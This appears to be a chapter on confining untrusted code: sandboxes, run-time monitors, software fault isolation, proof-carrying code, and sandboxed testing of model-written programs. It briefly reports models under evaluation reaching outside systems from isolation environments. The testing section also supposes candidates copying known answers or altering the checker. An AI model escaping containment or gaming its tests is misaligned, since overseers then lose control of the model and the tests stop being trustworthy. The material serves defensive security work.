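In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs someone else's program, the service, on his own data. Lampson thought designers already knew how to stop the service from reading or changing anything the customer hadn't allowed. But the service might still not do what its owner advertised, or it might leak the customer's data to its owner. Lampson saw certifying the program as the only general technical remedy for false advertising. Wrong outputs at least give the customer evidence for a complaint, whereas a leak usually leaves no sign.

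Lampson called the problem of preventing leaks the *confinement problem*. A service can leak data through files and messages, through the bill it sends, or by varying the computer's load in a pattern that another program can detect. He called this last kind of channel *covert* because nobody intended it to carry information.

Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would prevent leaks, but Lampson thought this quite impractical. He proposed instead that a confined program may call only programs that are themselves confined or that the customer trusts. The customer has to trust the central part of the operating system, since nobody can confine it. That part must also control the covert channels, perhaps by slowing the program down. Because this may be expensive, Lampson suggested that some customers might accept some leakage if the amount is limited.

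He noted that confinement is a constraint somebody imposes on a program when it runs, not a property of the program itself. Nobody has to understand the program first, which makes confinement attractive for code written by a language model.

### Four ways to confine a program

An operating system gives each running program, or *process*, its own set of memory addresses. The hardware uses tables to translate these into locations in physical memory. A process normally has no address that leads to another process's data, so it can't overwrite that data. But it can still ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files or network connections.

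Such a request is a *system call*. An ordinary process needs system calls to use files or the network, so people can restrict it by listing the calls it may make. For the averaging program, the list might include reading one file, printing and stopping. The kernel refuses any other call or ends the program. This method still relies on the kernel, which is a very large program in most operating systems, to handle the permitted calls correctly.

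A *virtual machine* gives the untrusted program what looks like a whole computer, with its own kernel. When that kernel tries to use a disk or a network card, a program called a hypervisor usually supplies an imitation. Even if the untrusted program takes over the kernel inside the virtual machine, it should control only the imitations. The user has to trust the hypervisor instead, and running a second operating system takes extra time and memory.

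WebAssembly is a low-level language that browsers translate into the chip's own instructions, adding restrictions in the process. The translated code adds the sandbox's starting address to every memory address the program uses, as Narayan, Garfinkel and colleagues explain in *Segue & ColorGuard*. If the sandbox starts at 70,000, a request for address 500 goes to 70,500. The memory next to the sandbox is unusable, so a program that overshoots the sandbox stops with an error. The program can reach files or the network only through functions the browser gives it. According to *Gobi* (2019), WebAssembly has replaced Google's Native Client as the browser sandbox for fast code.

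An environment called a sandbox may not actually isolate the program running in it. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a 2026 incident in which models under evaluation reached outside systems from environments meant to isolate them.

### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out which rules a monitor can enforce just by watching a program run and stopping it when necessary. The monitor checks each step before the program takes it and stops the program if the step would break the rule. It has no information about what the program will do later or what it would have done in other circumstances.

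Such a monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation shows within a finite number of steps. More exactly, if a run *s* breaks the rule, there must be a number *i* such that every run that starts with the first *i* steps of *s* also breaks it. Computer scientists call such a rule a *safety property*, because it requires that something bad never happens.

"Never write outside this folder" is a safety property. Any run that breaks it contains a first forbidden write, and nothing the program does afterwards can make the run acceptable. The monitor has to stop the program just before that write.

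"Eventually answer" is not a safety property. A program that has run for a week without answering might answer in the next second, so it can never be caught breaking the rule. A monitor could enforce "never take more than a million steps without answering" by stopping the program in time, but then the user gets no answer. No program could break a safety property if the monitor stopped it before its first step.

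Even some safety properties can't be enforced. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource. A violation would occur at a definite moment, but the monitor can't prevent it by stopping the program, because time keeps passing.

The leaks Lampson described are a different problem, because a monitor can't identify them by watching what a program reads and prints in one run. Suppose a program reads a secret digit, 7, and prints 7. It has leaked the digit if it would have printed 4 for a secret 4, but not if it always prints 7. The monitor records the same run in both cases, because they differ only in what the program would have printed for other digits.

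The monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as Schneider's example that a program may not send anything after it reads a file. To do this, the monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file. But the rule also blocks harmless messages, and whoever writes it must identify every operation that counts as sending. Schneider warns that some of these operations may be hidden deep in the system.

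The sandbox let the program print 15.75 because its rules were about files and connections. Schneider's result doesn't explain this, since "never print a wrong average" is also a safety property, which a run breaks at the moment of printing. To enforce that rule, a monitor would have to recognise a wrong average, so it would have to check the program's answers.

### Checking the code before it runs

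A sandbox is itself a program, and a mistake in it can invalidate its guarantee, so it helps if the part people have to trust is small enough to verify.

Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues (1993), in *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation*, devised a method that led to such a part, although their main aim was speed. They wanted to run untrusted modules inside a larger program without giving each its own process. On one of their computers, a round trip between two processes took about 205 microseconds, while a call into a module using their method took about 1.1 microseconds.

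Their method, *software fault isolation*, alters the module's machine code so that it can't write or jump outside its own area of memory. Suppose, using decimal numbers for simplicity, that the module's data occupy addresses 52,000 to 52,999. Before each write that might fall outside this range, extra instructions keep the last three digits of the address and replace the rest with 52. A write to 52,417 is unaffected, but a write to 81,417 goes to 52,417 instead. The module can no longer damage data outside its own area, but it may damage its own data and produce a wrong answer, because this version of the method doesn't report bad addresses.

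The extra instructions slowed programs by about 4 per cent on average, but they didn't stop a module from reading other data. Preventing that as well raised the slowdown to about 22 per cent on the same computer.

Users don't have to trust the compiler that adds these instructions, because a separate validator examines the finished code before it runs. A module could jump straight to a write and skip the correction, so Wahbe and colleagues reserved a register, a storage slot in the processor, for corrected addresses. The validator rejects any module that could leave an uncorrected address in that register.

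Other researchers then proved validators correct. *Software Fault Isolation for Robust Compilation* (2018) mentions a machine-verified checker for Native Client and a machine-verified system called ARMor for small embedded processors.

In *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System*, Sotoudeh and Yedidia (2025) automated most of this work for a newer system, Lightweight Fault Isolation. Its validator is just a list of permitted machine instructions, which a program can use in any order. Earlier versions permitted some instructions that changed registers in unexpected ways.

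The proof uses an invariant, like the proof about the loop that added whole numbers. This invariant includes the condition that the reserved registers hold suitable addresses. For each permitted instruction, a program proved two things that follow if the invariant is true beforehand. The instruction can't successfully read or write outside the sandbox, and afterwards either the invariant is still true or the untrusted code has stopped running. Since this applies to each permitted instruction separately, it applies to every program made from those instructions.

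Instructions on this processor are 32 bits long, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible instructions. The validator picked out the permitted ones, and a machine with 160 cores took about 20 hours to check them for each of the system's two variants. Sotoudeh and Yedidia found gaps in the written specification but no bugs in the validator. They assumed that the supporting software, which carries out the sandboxed program's requests, was correct. Nobody has verified that software, and a mistake in it could let a program do something forbidden even though the validator is sound.

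### Code that arrives with a proof

A validator like this accepts only programs built in a particular way. A more flexible approach lets the supplier prove that the program is safe. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) proposed this for code that runs inside an operating system's kernel, and *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) developed it further.

The host, which will run the code, publishes a safety policy that lists the permitted operations and the conditions for each, for instance that an address must be valid before a program reads from it. The supplier then sends the program with a proof. The host uses the code and the policy to derive a formula that must be true for the program to be safe, and checks that the proof establishes it. If it does, the program can run at full speed without a monitor. The proof is a certificate, so the host doesn't have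 to trust the supplier. If somebody changes the code or the proof in transit, either the check fails or the changed program is still safe.

Necula's main example is a function, written directly in machine instructions, that adds up the numbers in a list. The proof shows that the function reads only valid memory and, if it finishes, returns an integer, but not that the integer is the sum.

Linux developers are now considering a related idea for eBPF, a system that lets users load small programs into the kernel. The kernel already analyses these programs before running them, but it rejects some safe ones. In one example, a program has 800 bytes of space. It writes *u* bytes, then uses at most the remaining 800 − *u*, so it can't go past byte 800. But the kernel's analysis tracks only that each amount is between 0 and 800, so it can't rule out the program reaching byte 1,600. Interval arithmetic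 gave too loose a bound for the small neural network for the same reason.

Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, proposed that the kernel request a proof in such cases. Software outside the kernel would do the difficult reasoning, and the kernel would only check the result. In *VEP*, Wu, Feng and colleagues describe another system where programmers annotate their code to help verify it and a lightweight checker examines the proofs.

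Necula wrote that a host that has checked the proof can be "absolutely certain" that the code follows the policy, but this depends on the checker being correct. In *Keel*, Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026) found 13 bugs in the checker of about 5,000 lines for Sun's design. For some kinds of proof step, the checker read the premises but accepted the conclusion without checking that it followed from them. They showed that a forged certificate could get an unsafe program accepted.

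They wrote a replacement, Keel, and proved in Lean that it accepts a certificate only if the safety condition holds. On 1,891 test certificates, Keel accepted everything the old checker accepted, plus 16 valid ones the old checker rejected. It also rejected the forged certificates and was 1.3 times as fast overall.

Cai and colleagues list what users still have to trust, including the C compiler and the part of the kernel that specifies what must be proved. That part has had problems too. Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) spent four years verifying pieces of the kernel's analysis and found that some operations were unsound on their own, although a later step corrected their errors. The list in *Keel* omits Lean's kernel, which must also be correct for the proofs to be valid.

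### Running code in order to test it

Sandboxing makes it much faster to test untrusted programs. Without it, somebody would have to read a program from an unknown source before running it. In a sandbox, a computer can run the program on inputs with known answers and discard it if it gets them wrong. If a person takes half an hour to read a program and a computer takes a second to run it, 500 candidates take 250 hours to read but less than ten minutes to run. FunSearch's search for cap sets would hardly have been practical if people had needed to read every program first.

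The known answers should stay outside the sandbox, or a candidate could copy them instead of calculating. The program that compares the results should also stay outside, where a candidate can't alter it, just as Schneider wants a monitor to be out of reach of the program it monitors. Each candidate should get a fresh sandbox so that nothing left by one can affect the next.

Suppose the building manager tests her averaging program on the list 2, 4, 9, and then on 10, 20. It correctly returns 5 and 15, and it could pass a million more tests on lists without blanks. A list with a blank would expose the mistake, but only if she thought to include one and had decided how the program should treat the blank.

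Passing her tests shows that the program answered those questions correctly, which is evidence about other questions only if they are similar. If the sandbox works, she also knows that the program didn't write outside its folder during the tests, and that it won't when it processes tomorrow's readings, whatever they are, as long as she keeps it in the sandbox.

If she takes the program out of the sandbox because it passed its tests, she loses that guarantee. The program might contain a clean-up routine that deletes old files when the disk is nearly full, which never ran during the tests because the sandbox had plenty of space. The tests would be poor evidence of what the program will do on her own computer, even if it calculated every average correctly.

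For some tasks, she could combine the sandbox with a checker instead of relying on tests. If a program written by a model outputs a large cap set, a checker can confirm the result, while the sandbox limits what the program can do during the search. She then has to trust the checker and the sandbox, but not the program.
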